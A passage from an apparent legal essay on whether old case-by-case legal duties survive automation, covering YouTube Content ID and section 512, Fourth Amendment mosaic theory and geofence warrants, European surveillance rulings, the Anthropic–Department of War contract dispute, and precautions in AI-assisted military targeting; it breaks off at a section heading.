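| Appeals, including 94,343 that skipped the dispute stage | 179,008 |
| Appeals that uploaders lost | 81,833 |
| Formal removals after a lost appeal | 13,486 |
| Counter-notices | 2,996 |

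Section 512 governs only the last two rows. YouTube says a disagreement leaves its own system and enters the legal one when the owner requests removal. Under *Lenz*, an owner probably has no duty to consider fair use before then, so the duty probably arose in about 13,000 of more than a billion cases.

The 0.51% counts complaints, so it isn't an error rate. Uploaders may not complain because they don't know that the law allows the use, don't care who collects a few cents of advertising money, or would rather cut out the song. People who persist risk a formal removal and a "strike" against their account. Dispute results don't measure accuracy either, because the company that made the claim decides the first dispute and loses automatically if it doesn't answer within 30 days. Many of the uploaders' victories may mean only that the owner didn't reply.

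Uploaders successfully disputed about 8.7 million claims in 2025, or 0.35% of the total. If nearly every wrongly accused uploader disputed the claim, Content ID would be extremely accurate. If one claim in twenty were wrong, there would be 125 million wrong claims, and uploaders would have successfully disputed only 7% of them. The published figures fit either case. When YouTube first released such numbers in 2021, *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post on European copyright law, cited them as proof that "overblocking is real". The digital rights group EFF objected that users can't protest by leaving because they have no comparable site to move to.

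A better way to measure accuracy is to upload works whose status is known. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this with several thousand private videos. Content ID flagged 45% of those it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The technology was advanced, and the researchers mainly blamed YouTube's rules on who may use the system and people who claim works they don't own. The 45% is not the share of wrong claims on YouTube as a whole, because ordinary uploads differ from the test videos. But the test shows that a system with hardly any disputes can still make many mistakes.

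Case-by-case review works worst for mistakes like a bad reference file, because a successful dispute frees only one video, while deleting the file releases every claim that came from it. YouTube describes a news channel that uploaded public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover. Content ID then made claims against everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA.

### The European answer

The EU's 2019 copyright directive went further than section 512. Article 17 makes large sharing platforms responsible for infringing uploads unless they make best efforts to obtain licences and to block works that owners have identified. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the parts that in practice require filters, arguing that they restrict freedom of expression.

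In April 2022, in *Poland v Parliament* (case C-401/19), the court rejected the challenge but held that a filter that does not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would violate freedom of expression. It added that the directive can't require platforms to block content if they would have to make an independent legal assessment to find it unlawful. A filter can therefore block an exact copy of a film, but a person needs to judge a possible parody.

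This resembles the test the American judges wrote in 2015 and then deleted. The European version is firmer because a filter must meet it to be lawful, while the American test only gave an example of good practice. But the European court did not specify how many mistakes are too many or who should count them.

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers all kinds of illegal content. Platforms must decide on notices carefully and objectively, and give affected users a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automation. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means. Companies must also publish the error rates of their automated tools. Google, for example, reports twice a year on Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube.

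So a machine may make the first decision, and a person has to take part only if somebody complains. If the same rule applied to Content ID and each review took five minutes, checking all of the 2025 claims would take about 158,000 full-time reviewers, while checking only the disputed ones would take about 800. A large company can afford to hire 800 people, but the number is that low only because so few people complain, and some of those who stay silent have been wronged.

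The requirement to give reasons has worked less well. Platforms send their statements to a public database, which has collected billions since it opened in September 2023. In its first 100 days, the eight largest social media platforms filed about 353 million. At that rate, software must write the reasons as well as apply the rules, mostly by choosing from fixed categories. A statement of reasons is therefore no longer evidence that anyone thought about the post, though it still tells the user which rule the platform applied and whether a machine applied it, and researchers can look for patterns in the statements.

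### An hour, three hours, two days

Section 512 sets no fixed time for removal, but newer laws do, because an intimate photograph or a video of an attack can do most of its harm within hours.

| Law | Who first judges the content unlawful | Time to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation, since June 2022 | A national authority | 1 hour |
| US Take It Down Act, in force for platforms since May 2026 | The person in the intimate image, or a representative | 48 hours |
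| India's amended rules, since February 2026 | A court or the government | 3 hours (previously 36) |
| The same Indian rules, for intimate images | The person who complains | 2 hours (previously 24) |

The shortest deadline in the table, one hour, may be the least likely to cause mistakes by platforms. When a European authority orders a removal, an official has already considered the particular post, and the platform only has to find it. The European Commission knew of at least 349 such orders by the end of 2023, fewer than the number of addresses Google Search receives in three seconds. An hour is too short for the platform to question an order, so protection against mistaken orders depends on the authority's care and on a court that can overturn them afterwards.

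India's three-hour rule has the same structure but covers a much wider range of content, and the government can be both the complainant and the judge. A platform that doubts an order has hardly any time to get legal advice. If it does nothing for three hours, it could lose its immunity for what users post.

Under the Take It Down Act, the platform itself must judge each request. The 48-hour deadline is plenty of time to judge one photograph, and most requests about fake or stolen intimate images should probably be granted quickly. But the Act has no counter-notice process, and it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, so the cheapest policy is to accept nearly every request. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a platform that fails to remove images, but nobody has an equivalent power over one that removes too many. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts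 to find identical copies. Software is well suited to this task because somebody has already judged the original.

Evidence of how these deadlines affect lawful speech is thin. The American duty is only half a year old, and the Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or refuse. The clearest official warning that such deadlines could suppress lawful speech came from France's Constitutional Council. In June 2020 it struck down a law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal hate speech and one hour to remove terrorist content or child abuse images reported by the police. The Council thought the short deadlines and heavy fines would push platforms to remove lawful posts. In 2022 it accepted a law that put the EU's one-hour removal orders into effect and allowed a quick appeal to a judge. The two decisions suggest that the Council objected more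 to the lack of a judge than to the one-hour deadline.

### Douek's case for judging the system

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, a 2022 article in the Harvard Law Review, law professor Evelyn Douek argues that lawmakers wrongly picture content moderation as a kind of court, in which a platform applies a rule to a post and the user can appeal. Most of the important choices come earlier, when companies decide how to train the software, how much certainty to require before it acts, and which languages get enough staff. An appeal corrects one result but doesn't change these choices.

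Suppose a platform's filter screens a million uploads, 10,000 of which infringe copyright. At a strict threshold, it catches 9,000 of them and wrongly blocks 9,900 lawful uploads. At a cautious threshold, it catches 7,000 and wrongly blocks 990. Someone at the company has to choose between letting through 2,000 more infringing uploads and wrongly blocking 8,910 more lawful ones, and that choice won't be visible in a hearing about a single upload.

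Douek wants regulators to look at the whole process. Companies would separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth and government relations, keep records of how they make decisions, and publish plans that outsiders can compare with what the companies did. They would also review complaints as a group to find faults, as YouTube does when it traces many bad claims to one reference file.

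The main objection is that this weakens the individual's claim. Whether Lenz's video was lawful did not depend on how often Universal was right about other videos, so a 99% accuracy rate would have given her no reason to accept its removal. Someone who earns a living from a channel can lose it through an error that the company considers tolerable. Errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people, such as speakers of a language that the software handles badly, even when average accuracy is high.

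Companies can also follow process rules only on paper, as Knight Capital did when it reviewed its trading controls, and a platform could treat a moderation plan the same way. Douek recognises this danger but replies that appeals can be for show too. She's right that millions of appeals need not add up to a good system. That is a reason to add duties that cover the whole system, but it doesn't justify dropping the individual's right to an answer. The Digital Services Act keeps complaints for everyone and also makes the largest services assess and reduce the risks their systems create.

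### What is left of the duty to consider each work

Section 512 still covers an automated notice, since somebody sends it and states a belief. But it does not cover most of what now happens, because Content ID lets owners collect the advertising money without sending a notice. Congress could not have foreseen such a system in 1998, and an old rule can stop covering the activity it was written to govern without anybody breaking it.

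Whether anyone can still perform the duty depends on the kind of case. A person can't look at 14 million addresses a day, but a program can handle complete copies of a film, which need little consideration. Fair use and parody need more judgement, but once software has removed the obvious copies, few enough of these cases may remain for people to handle. People can do this on a smaller scale, as they do with YouTube's ordinary complaint form. In the second half of 2023, YouTube's staff rejected about 6% of the form's removal requests as likely false claims of ownership, and sometimes asked senders to confirm that they had considered fair use.

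The notice procedure still gets pirated copies offline without a lawsuit, as intended, and it probably works better for copyright owners than anyone expected in 1998. It does much less for people like Lenz. To protect them, Congress relied first on the sender's conscience, which software has largely replaced, and then on their own persistence, which few people have enough of.

Proving a breach is the hardest part. Lenz could show that Universal had not considered fair use because she could question the employee who had watched her video. Someone challenging an automated notice would need to learn how the program works, and could recover very little, since the court allowed Lenz to seek only nominal damages unless she could prove more. A regulator could learn more by paying qualified people to check a random sample of undisputed claims. If one in twenty were wrong, the owner or the platform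 would have to change the program, which would also help people who never complained.

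## Can many lawful observations add up to unlawful surveillance?

Police officers do not need permission to look at what anyone can see. An officer may watch a man leave his house, follow his car through town and write down when he parks. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and the police generally need a warrant before they search. To issue one, a magistrate must find probable cause (a fair probability of turning up evidence) and specify what the police may search. But watching the man's car isn't a search, because drivers show their movements to everyone on the road. Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, American judges have asked whether the police intruded on something a person reasonably expected to keep private.

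Like the copyright rules, this rule applies to one act at a time, so if the police may follow the man on Monday, they may follow him every day for a year. Until recently the total hardly mattered, because no police force could afford to follow many people for long. Surden would call that expense a structural constraint.

### What it costs to follow one person

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates what US federal agents spend to follow one car in secret around the clock. An agent costs about $50 an hour. A single pursuing car is easy to notice and easy to lose, so the team needs five cars, one for each direction the target might take and another to move ahead of them. With running costs, the total is $275 an hour, or $184,800 over four weeks (672 hours).

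| Method | Cost of 28 days | How many times cheaper than five cars |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $184,800 | |
| Five agents on foot | $168,000 | 1.1 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | 2.6 |
| GPS device on the target's car | $240 | 770 |
| Location data from the phone company | $30 to $2,800 | 66 to 6,160 |

The GPS device is cheap to use because it needs almost no labour. Two agents spend an hour attaching it and another hour removing it, and the subscription costs $40 a month. The estimates exclude equipment prices and the time spent studying the results.

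Based on these figures, Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb that using a new technique is a search, and requires a warrant, if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. The warrant requirement would replace the cost barrier that the technology removed.

The rule gives police and judges a numerical test, but the result depends on the phone company's price and how long the tracking lasts. On the same estimates, following someone for two hours with a beeper would cost about $410. Sprint charged $30 for a month of a customer's locations, while AT&T charged at least $125. Taken literally, the rule would make two hours of tracking a search of Sprint's customer but not of AT&T's. Bankston and Soltani compare costs over a day or more, and over those periods tracking through any of the phone companies is more than ten times cheaper than using a beeper.

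The rule also depends on which older technique a judge picks for comparison. Sprint's $30 is an eighth of the GPS device's $240, which falls short of the rule's factor of ten, so if GPS were the standard, tracking a phone would need no warrant. Bankston and Soltani avoid this result by treating GPS and phone tracking as one generation of technology and comparing both with the beeper. That seems sensible, but it is a judgement, and the rule was meant to reduce the need for judgement. Bankston and Soltani also admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

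### From a beeper to a month of GPS

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a beeper in a container of chloroform that a suspect bought, and its signal helped them follow a car from Minnesota to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't a search, since anyone on the road could have seen the car. Knotts objected that such a rule would let the police watch any citizen 24 hours a day. The Court replied that if "dragnet-type" surveillance ever became possible, "different constitutional principles" might apply.

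In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and recorded his movements for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search, but they disagreed about why. Five relied on the police physically attaching the device to his property, a reason that doesn't help someone whose phone reports her position without anybody touching it. Five justices, including one from the first group, thought the long monitoring was itself a search.

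Justice Alito, writing for four of those five, joked that the eighteenth-century equivalent would have needed a very tiny constable hiding in a coach for weeks. He wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". He accepted short-term monitoring on public streets and considered four weeks clearly too long, but he did not say where the line fell between them.

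### The mosaic theory

Lawyers call the idea behind the concurring opinions in *Jones* the mosaic theory. It holds that a series of observations can be a search even though none of them is a search by itself, much as a mosaic shows a picture that no single tile contains. The appeals court that heard the case before it reached the Supreme Court gave the example of a woman who visits a gynaecologist. An observer learns little from that visit alone, but a good deal if she goes to a baby shop some weeks later. The court added that a stranger might see any one of a person's trips, but practically nobody would see them all.

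Orin Kerr, whose work influenced Craig's idea of neutrality in copyright, agrees with part of this reasoning. In 2011 he described a pattern he called equilibrium-adjustment. Judges tighten the rules when a new tool gives the police more power and loosen them when a new tool helps criminals, to restore roughly the old balance. The car is one of his examples of a tool that helps criminals. A suspect can drive evidence away while an officer is finding a magistrate, so judges let the police search cars without a warrant more readily than houses. Kerr thinks judges are right to make such adjustments.

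In 2012, however, he argued against the mosaic theory as a way of making them. Judges had normally looked at police conduct step by step and asked whether each step was a search. Under the mosaic theory they must decide which steps to put together, and Kerr doubted that they could do so consistently. For example:

- How many days of watching make a mosaic, and does the answer depend on the crime?
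- Do the police add a week of GPS data to a week of camera footage?
- If officers stop for a month, does the count start again?
- Does the search happen when they collect the data, or only when someone analyses it?

He also objected to basing the answer on what people expect. Few people know how often the police use a given technique, so some will guess that it is common and others that it is rare.

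These are fair objections, and anyone who drafts instructions for police officers would want answers. But they are objections to one method, and some method is still needed. A rule that applies only to single steps is very clear, but it would allow the police to follow everybody forever as long as they could do it from the street. Kerr's answer was that judges could adjust the balance with clear rules about particular techniques and Congress could do the rest, but Congress has mostly not done so.

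### Seven days and a whole city

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), officers investigating a series of shop robberies asked phone companies for a suspect's location records. Each time a phone connects to a mast, the company logs it. One company handed over 127 days of records, averaging 101 location points a day and totaling nearly 13,000. An order to another company covered seven days. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days of records was a search. It left open whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant.

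The majority had two reasons beyond the amount of data. First, people carry phones into homes, doctors' offices and political offices, where a car cannot go. Second, the phone company had in effect already followed everyone, so the police could choose a suspect later and look up his past movements. With a GPS device, they have to choose whom to follow before they can learn where he goes.

The Court also had to deal with the third-party doctrine, a rule from 1970s cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers. Under that rule, people give up their expectation of privacy in information they hand to a business. The majority declined to extend it to phone location data, which reveals far more and which people don't really choose to share.

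An appeals court soon applied this reasoning to the surveillance of an entire city. In 2020 Baltimore's police hired a company to fly camera planes over the city for six months. The planes filmed about 90% of Baltimore for up to 12 hours a day, and the company kept the images for 45 days. Each person appeared as a dot too small to recognise, but after a shooting, analysts could follow the dots near the scene backwards and forwards in time and use street cameras to identify the people.

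In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit held, by eight votes to seven, that looking through this record was a search. The majority thought that a dot leaving a particular house each morning could identify a person as well as a name could. The dissenters replied that the planes did not fly at night, so nobody could follow a dot from one day to the next, and that a city with so many murders should be free to try the programme. Baltimore had already ended it. The close vote probably shows how hard it is to apply a ruling about one man's phone to footage of everybody, in which each person appears briefly and as a blur.

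### Everyone near the bank

The newest American ruling largely avoids the counting problem. On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Surveillance footage seemed to show him talking on a phone beforehand, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a "geofence warrant", which made Google find the phones that had been within 150 metres of the building. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes how it worked:

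1. Google provided data without names for the 19 users who had been inside the circle in the half hour before or after the robbery.
2. The police picked nine of them, and Google showed where those nine had gone over two hours, outside the circle as well as inside it.
3. The police picked three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged.

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The data came from Location History, an optional service that recorded a phone's location to within about 20 metres roughly every two minutes. That is about 720 points a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*.

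On 29 June 2026 the Court held, by six votes to three, that the police had carried out a search. The government had argued that two hours were too few to reveal much about anyone's life. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that even a single trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer is private enough to deserve protection, and that a judge does not excuse a wiretap because it was short. She added that two hours from a complete archive differ from two hours of following somebody, because the police could look back over everything and choose the two hours they wanted. The short period therefore made the search more convenient for them without making it much less intrusive.

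She also used an objection like Kerr's against the government. If obtaining six hours of data were not a search, she asked, could an officer request six hours in the morning and another six after lunch, and would state and federal investigators each get their own allowance? Kerr had raised such puzzles to defend the old step-by-step approach. In *Chatrie* they led to the opposite result, because the Court treated any access to the archive as a search, whatever the amount. So the difficulty of drawing a line is not enough, by itself, to decide whether access is a search.

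Justice Alito dissented. According to the Federalist Society's summary, he thought *Carpenter* should not extend to two hours of data around a public place from a service that users had switched on voluntarily. This is consistent with his opinion in *Jones*, where he accepted short monitoring. On the facts of *Chatrie*, the majority has the better argument about choice, because Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Justice Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but his reason was that the data was Chatrie's property.

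The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit, which must also reconsider whether prosecutors may use the evidence anyway because the officers acted in good faith.

*Chatrie* does not settle the mosaic question for cameras. Justice Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because that case involved only public roads, whereas people carry phones indoors. Licence plate readers photograph cars on public roads, and taking one photograph is still not a search. According to The Flaw, a legal magazine, the company Flock Safety scans 20 billion vehicles a month, stores the results in a national database and sends alerts to officers within seconds. With nearly 300 million registered vehicles in the United States, that would be about 70 sightings of each per month if they were spread evenly. Carpenter's phone produced more location records than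 that in a day. But 70 sightings are enough to show where someone sleeps and works, and the existing cases do not establish whether collecting them is a search.

### The European question

European judges usually don't have to decide whether something counts as a search. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to respect for private life, and the European Court of Human Rights treats even storing personal data as an interference with that right. The government must then show that the interference had a basis in law and was necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. A minor interference needs only a modest justification, so judges don't have to identify the exact day when watching someone becomes unlawful.

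*Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) directly concerned mass surveillance. The British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, intercepted huge amounts of traffic from internet cables and searched it with "selectors", such as email addresses. The court divided the process into collecting the traffic, searching it, having an analyst read the results, and keeping or sharing them. It thought the intrusion grew with each stage, so software that scans and discards a message intrudes much less on the sender than an analyst who reads it.

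The court allowed bulk interception but required states to build safeguards into every stage of the system, including independent approval at the start, supervision during the operation and review afterwards. Britain had fallen short because a minister approved the warrants instead of someone independent of the government, the applications did not list the kinds of selector the agency would use, and nobody had to approve selectors linked to a particular person.

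Privacy campaigners won the case, but some of them disliked that the court had accepted the collection of everybody's traffic in principle. An American magistrate could hardly approve a warrant to intercept everyone. But the Strasbourg test provides some safeguards for nearly everything, while the American test provides none for whatever falls outside the definition of a search.

### Faces in a crowd

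Live facial recognition shows what proportionality can miss. A camera scans the faces of people walking past, and software compares each one with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, passed such cameras in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018, during trials by South Wales Police. The force probably scanned about half a million faces in those trials. It immediately deleted the data for faces that did not match.

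In August 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled in his favour because the law gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. The force had also carried out a faulty data protection assessment and had not properly checked whether the software worked less well for women or ethnic minorities.

Bridges argued that the lower court should have weighed the effect on everyone the cameras scanned, not only on him. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument. It held that the effect on each person was negligible and that proportionality was "not a question of simple multiplication", so half a million negligible intrusions carried no more weight than one.

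The court's answer makes some sense. Because the force deleted the faces that did not match, the scans never combined into the kind of file on a person that worried the judges in *Jones* and *Carpenter*. A system that kept every face for a year would be different, even if it scanned fewer people. But the answer leaves out effects on the public as a whole. If people avoid a protest because cameras are scanning the route, the loss falls on the protest and on everyone who might have heard it, and that loss will not appear in any individual case.

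That effect was easier to see in *Glukhin v. Russia*, which the Strasbourg court decided in July 2023. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him online, apparently identified him with facial recognition software, and arrested him in the metro a few days later, probably with the help of live cameras. A Russian court fined him for not giving notice of his one-man demonstration. The Strasbourg court found that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester over a minor offence violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression, and said that live facial recognition needs an especially strong justification.

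Neither ruling gives police a list of permitted uses. British forces still rely on a mixture of common law powers, human rights, data protection and equality law, and their own policies. In December 2025 the Home Office, the interior ministry, opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for police use of facial recognition. The consultation is a significant concession in one field by a government that has generally preferred to rely on existing law.

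Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, except to search for missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. Each approval must limit the time, place and people covered. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions.

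Under these rules, Russia's use of live cameras to find Glukhin would be unlawful from the start, without any weighing of interests. A force like South Wales Police could not decide for itself to scan a shopping street for everyone on a general list of wanted people. The ban's weakness is that it applies only to live use. Officers who record the crowd and search the footage the next day face much lighter requirements, although the search can reveal the same things. Legislators anticipated that police might add a short delay to avoid the ban, so it covers that case too, but the boundary between "live" and "later" still matters more than it should.

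### Data that the state already has or can buy

All these cases concern information that the state gathered or demanded. Governments also hold tax returns, benefit claims, driving licences and immigration records, which people supplied for separate purposes. The US Privacy Act of 1974 restricts sharing between agencies, but it lets an agency share records for a "routine use" announced in advance, and agencies have defined some of these uses broadly. When one agency passes a file to another, a judge ordinarily has no new search to consider.

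Agencies can also buy data. Many phone apps collect users' locations for advertising and sell them to data brokers, some of which sell to the police or the military. The argument that this needs no warrant is that the Fourth Amendment limits only what the government takes, and a purchase from a willing seller takes nothing from anybody. On this view, since anyone with the money could buy the same records, the government needs no more permission than an advertiser does. In 2021 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercially available data.

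*Chatrie* weakens this argument but does not defeat it. The majority wrote that people who use their phones normally do not thereby share private information in a way that lets it pass freely to the government. That reasoning fits the advertising trade quite well. However, the ruling concerned a demand that Google had to obey, and a judge could limit it to such demands. The law on communications companies has a similar gap. A phone company generally may not give customers' records to the government without legal process, but it may give some of them to other businesses, which may be free to sell them to the government.

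In 2024 the US House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for such purchases, but the Senate did not vote on it. The best argument against the bill is that a foreign spy service could go on buying records that the FBI could not, and that a warrant is little use to an analyst who doesn't yet have a suspect. That argument supports buying the data under supervision, but it doesn't explain why an agency should be able to buy what a judge would refuse to let it demand.

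Before AI, the size of these collections gave people some protection. Bankston and Soltani's figure of $240 for a month of GPS tracking excludes the cost of analyzing the data, which hardly matters for one suspect but does for a city. Suppose an agency buys a month of location data for 100,000 people, and an analyst paid $50 an hour needs an hour per file to work out where the person lives, works, worships and sees a doctor. The analysis would take 100,000 hours and cost $5 million. If software can do it for ten cents a file, the agency pays $10,000. The data and the law are the same in both cases, but only the software makes the analysis cheap enough for an agency to bother with.

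Software can also search without a suspect, by looking through everyone's journeys for a pattern that somebody has called suspicious. Suppose 20 of the 100,000 people are dangerous and the program wrongly flags one innocent person in 200. It will flag about 500 innocent people and at most 20 dangerous ones. No magistrate would find probable cause from a place on that list alone. But if neither the purchase nor the analysis was a search, the police don't have to ask a magistrate until they want to do something more.

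### The quarrel over "all lawful purposes"

In 2026 this gap became part of a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The Department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the two signed a $200 million contract that barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording.

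Anthropic refused on 26 February. In its statement, the company accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and it supported lawful foreign intelligence work. But it called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", DW reported. It argued that some such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, it said, and AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

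Sean Parnell, the Department's spokesman, said the Department was asking only to use the model "for all lawful purposes". According to Zeale, Emil Michael, the under secretary, argued that the Department would never engage in mass domestic surveillance because it was already unlawful.

Both statements could be sincere, because "mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning. If it means intercepting everyone's calls without a warrant, Michael is right that the law forbids it, and the Department would lose little by accepting the clause. If it includes buying location records and analysing them with software, Anthropic is right that much of it is probably lawful, and an "all lawful purposes" clause would permit it. An "all lawful purposes" clause puts the sufficiency argument into a contract, so it protects people only as far as existing law does.

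The Department had a serious argument about who should decide. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, objected to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, but they cannot elect or remove Anthropic's managers. A contract term is also a weak safeguard for the public, since the parties can change it and another supplier may not ask for it. In Anthropic's favor, a company is normally free to refuse work, and banning a use that the Department says it does not want is a narrow condition.

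When Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the Department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the Department had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, holding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny reported that the majority found "ample support" for the Department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk covered by the statute.

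On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary by Krumins and Ligon (2026), described the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The judges have been deciding questions about procurement, free speech and fair procedure. They did not have to decide whether an agency may have AI go through purchased records of millions of Americans, and the two sides still disagree about it.

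### Who can object

The first of the four questions about old duties is whether their words still cover the conduct, and here American law has done better than its critics might have expected. Judges have applied the eighteenth-century phrase "unreasonable searches" to satellites and phones without amending the Constitution. But they took 43 years to answer, in *Chatrie*, the question they left open in *Knotts*, and "searches" still does not clearly cover plate readers or purchases.

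The duty can also still be performed case by case. A magistrate can read a warrant application however many phones it concerns, and the courts of a large country can manage 11,000 applications a year between them. Judging the people inside the circle one by one is harder. The magistrate in *Chatrie* approved a place and a time, but the warrant said little about how officers should choose nine people from 19 or three from nine. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have held that those steps were unlawful. The speed of the technology did not prevent human review, since a second visit to the magistrate before Google revealed any names would have taken little time, but nobody had required one.

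Whether the duty achieves its purpose depends on how much it leaves out. Requiring a warrant for phone records is a real obstacle for an agency, but companies can still keep the records, and an agency that can buy similar ones has less need of a warrant. Google's redesign may have protected its users more than the ruling did. In July 2025, almost a year before the Court's decision, Google moved Location History from its central servers to people's phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence requests for that data. Surden might see this as a new structural constraint, though a company can remove it as easily as it built it.

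Breaches are hard to find and harder to remedy. The usual American remedy, excluding the evidence from trial, helps only people who are charged, and even Chatrie may not benefit if the good-faith exception applies. The other people whose movements Google disclosed had no trial at which to object, and they may not know about the disclosure. Bridges could sue because he saw the police van, and in *Glukhin* the judges had to infer from the circumstances that the police had used facial recognition at all. Someone whose records an agency buys and analyzes with software has no such clue. The Strasbourg court's insistence on independent review of the whole operation therefore matters for secret surveillance, because an inspector with access to the search logs may be the only person outside the agency who is in a position to complain.

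## Can precautions be taken when targets are produced faster than people can check them?

Armies use some of the same data as police forces, such as phone locations and lists of contacts, to decide whom to attack. Software can now search these data and propose targets far faster than intelligence officers could. If a person still approves each attack, the program is an AI decision-support system, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

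The main rule for the person who approves an attack is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It obliges anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian building. It also requires them to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, to limit harm to civilians nearby. Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, but the duty to verify is probably also customary law, which binds every state and covers wars against armed groups. Verification comes before the better-known rule of proportionality, because nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing what the target is.

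### What "feasible" allows

Lawyers usually define "feasible" precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, points out that this makes the duty to take precautions unusual. An army can't defend a deliberate attack on civilians by citing the military disadvantage of sparing them, but it can lawfully skip a check on military grounds, for example because the check would slow its operations, endanger its troops or let targets escape. On Wolf's reading, a check is feasible, and therefore compulsory, if its humanitarian benefit, mainly the number of civilians it would save, outweighs its military disadvantage.

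This resembles Judge Hand's formula for reasonable care, except that a commander has to compare civilian lives with lost chances to hit the enemy, which have no common unit. Wolf does not provide a way to convert one into the other, so two honest commanders might disagree about whether the same check was feasible. But if a way of choosing targets is wrong extremely often and nobody corrects the mistakes, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which is unlawful however useful it is.

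### Where a civilian can become a target

Most of the legal debate about these systems has concerned the officer who approves a target, and how much time that officer has. Wolf argues that the duty to verify also covers everything that happens earlier, because a mistake at any stage can kill a civilian. He distinguishes these stages:

| Stage | How a civilian could become a target | Possible precaution |
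|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Lawyers wrongly class a whole group of people as lawful targets | Review the definition before anyone uses it |
| Choice of method | The army uses software that makes more mistakes than its analysts would | Compare the two, and use the analysts where they do better |
| Choice of features | The signs that the software looks for are also common among civilians | Measure how many of the people it flags are civilians, then find better signs or demand more of them |
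| Classification | The software malfunctions, or an officer approves a bad proposal | Test the software, and give the officer time and separate information |
| Identification and location | The right name leads to the wrong person or building | Confirm who is there from another source |

The choice of features is the least familiar stage. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's forces, and his uniform is only a sign of that, though usually a reliable one. Fighters who hide among civilians wear no uniform, so an army has to combine several weaker signs. In Wolf's example, someone who shows all ten signs has a 90% chance of being a fighter, while someone who shows eight has a 70% chance. Requiring all ten signs spares more civilians but misses more fighters. As with the platform filters that Douek describes, somebody has to set the threshold, and setting it too low puts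 civilians on the target list before any officer reviews the names.

Mistakes at different stages also add up. Suppose nine out of ten people the software classifies as fighters really are fighters, and the army finds the right person nine times out of ten. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, only 81% of attacks hit a fighter the army meant to hit. An army that reported only the 90% figure for its classification software would leave out almost half of its mistakes.

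### Twenty seconds a name

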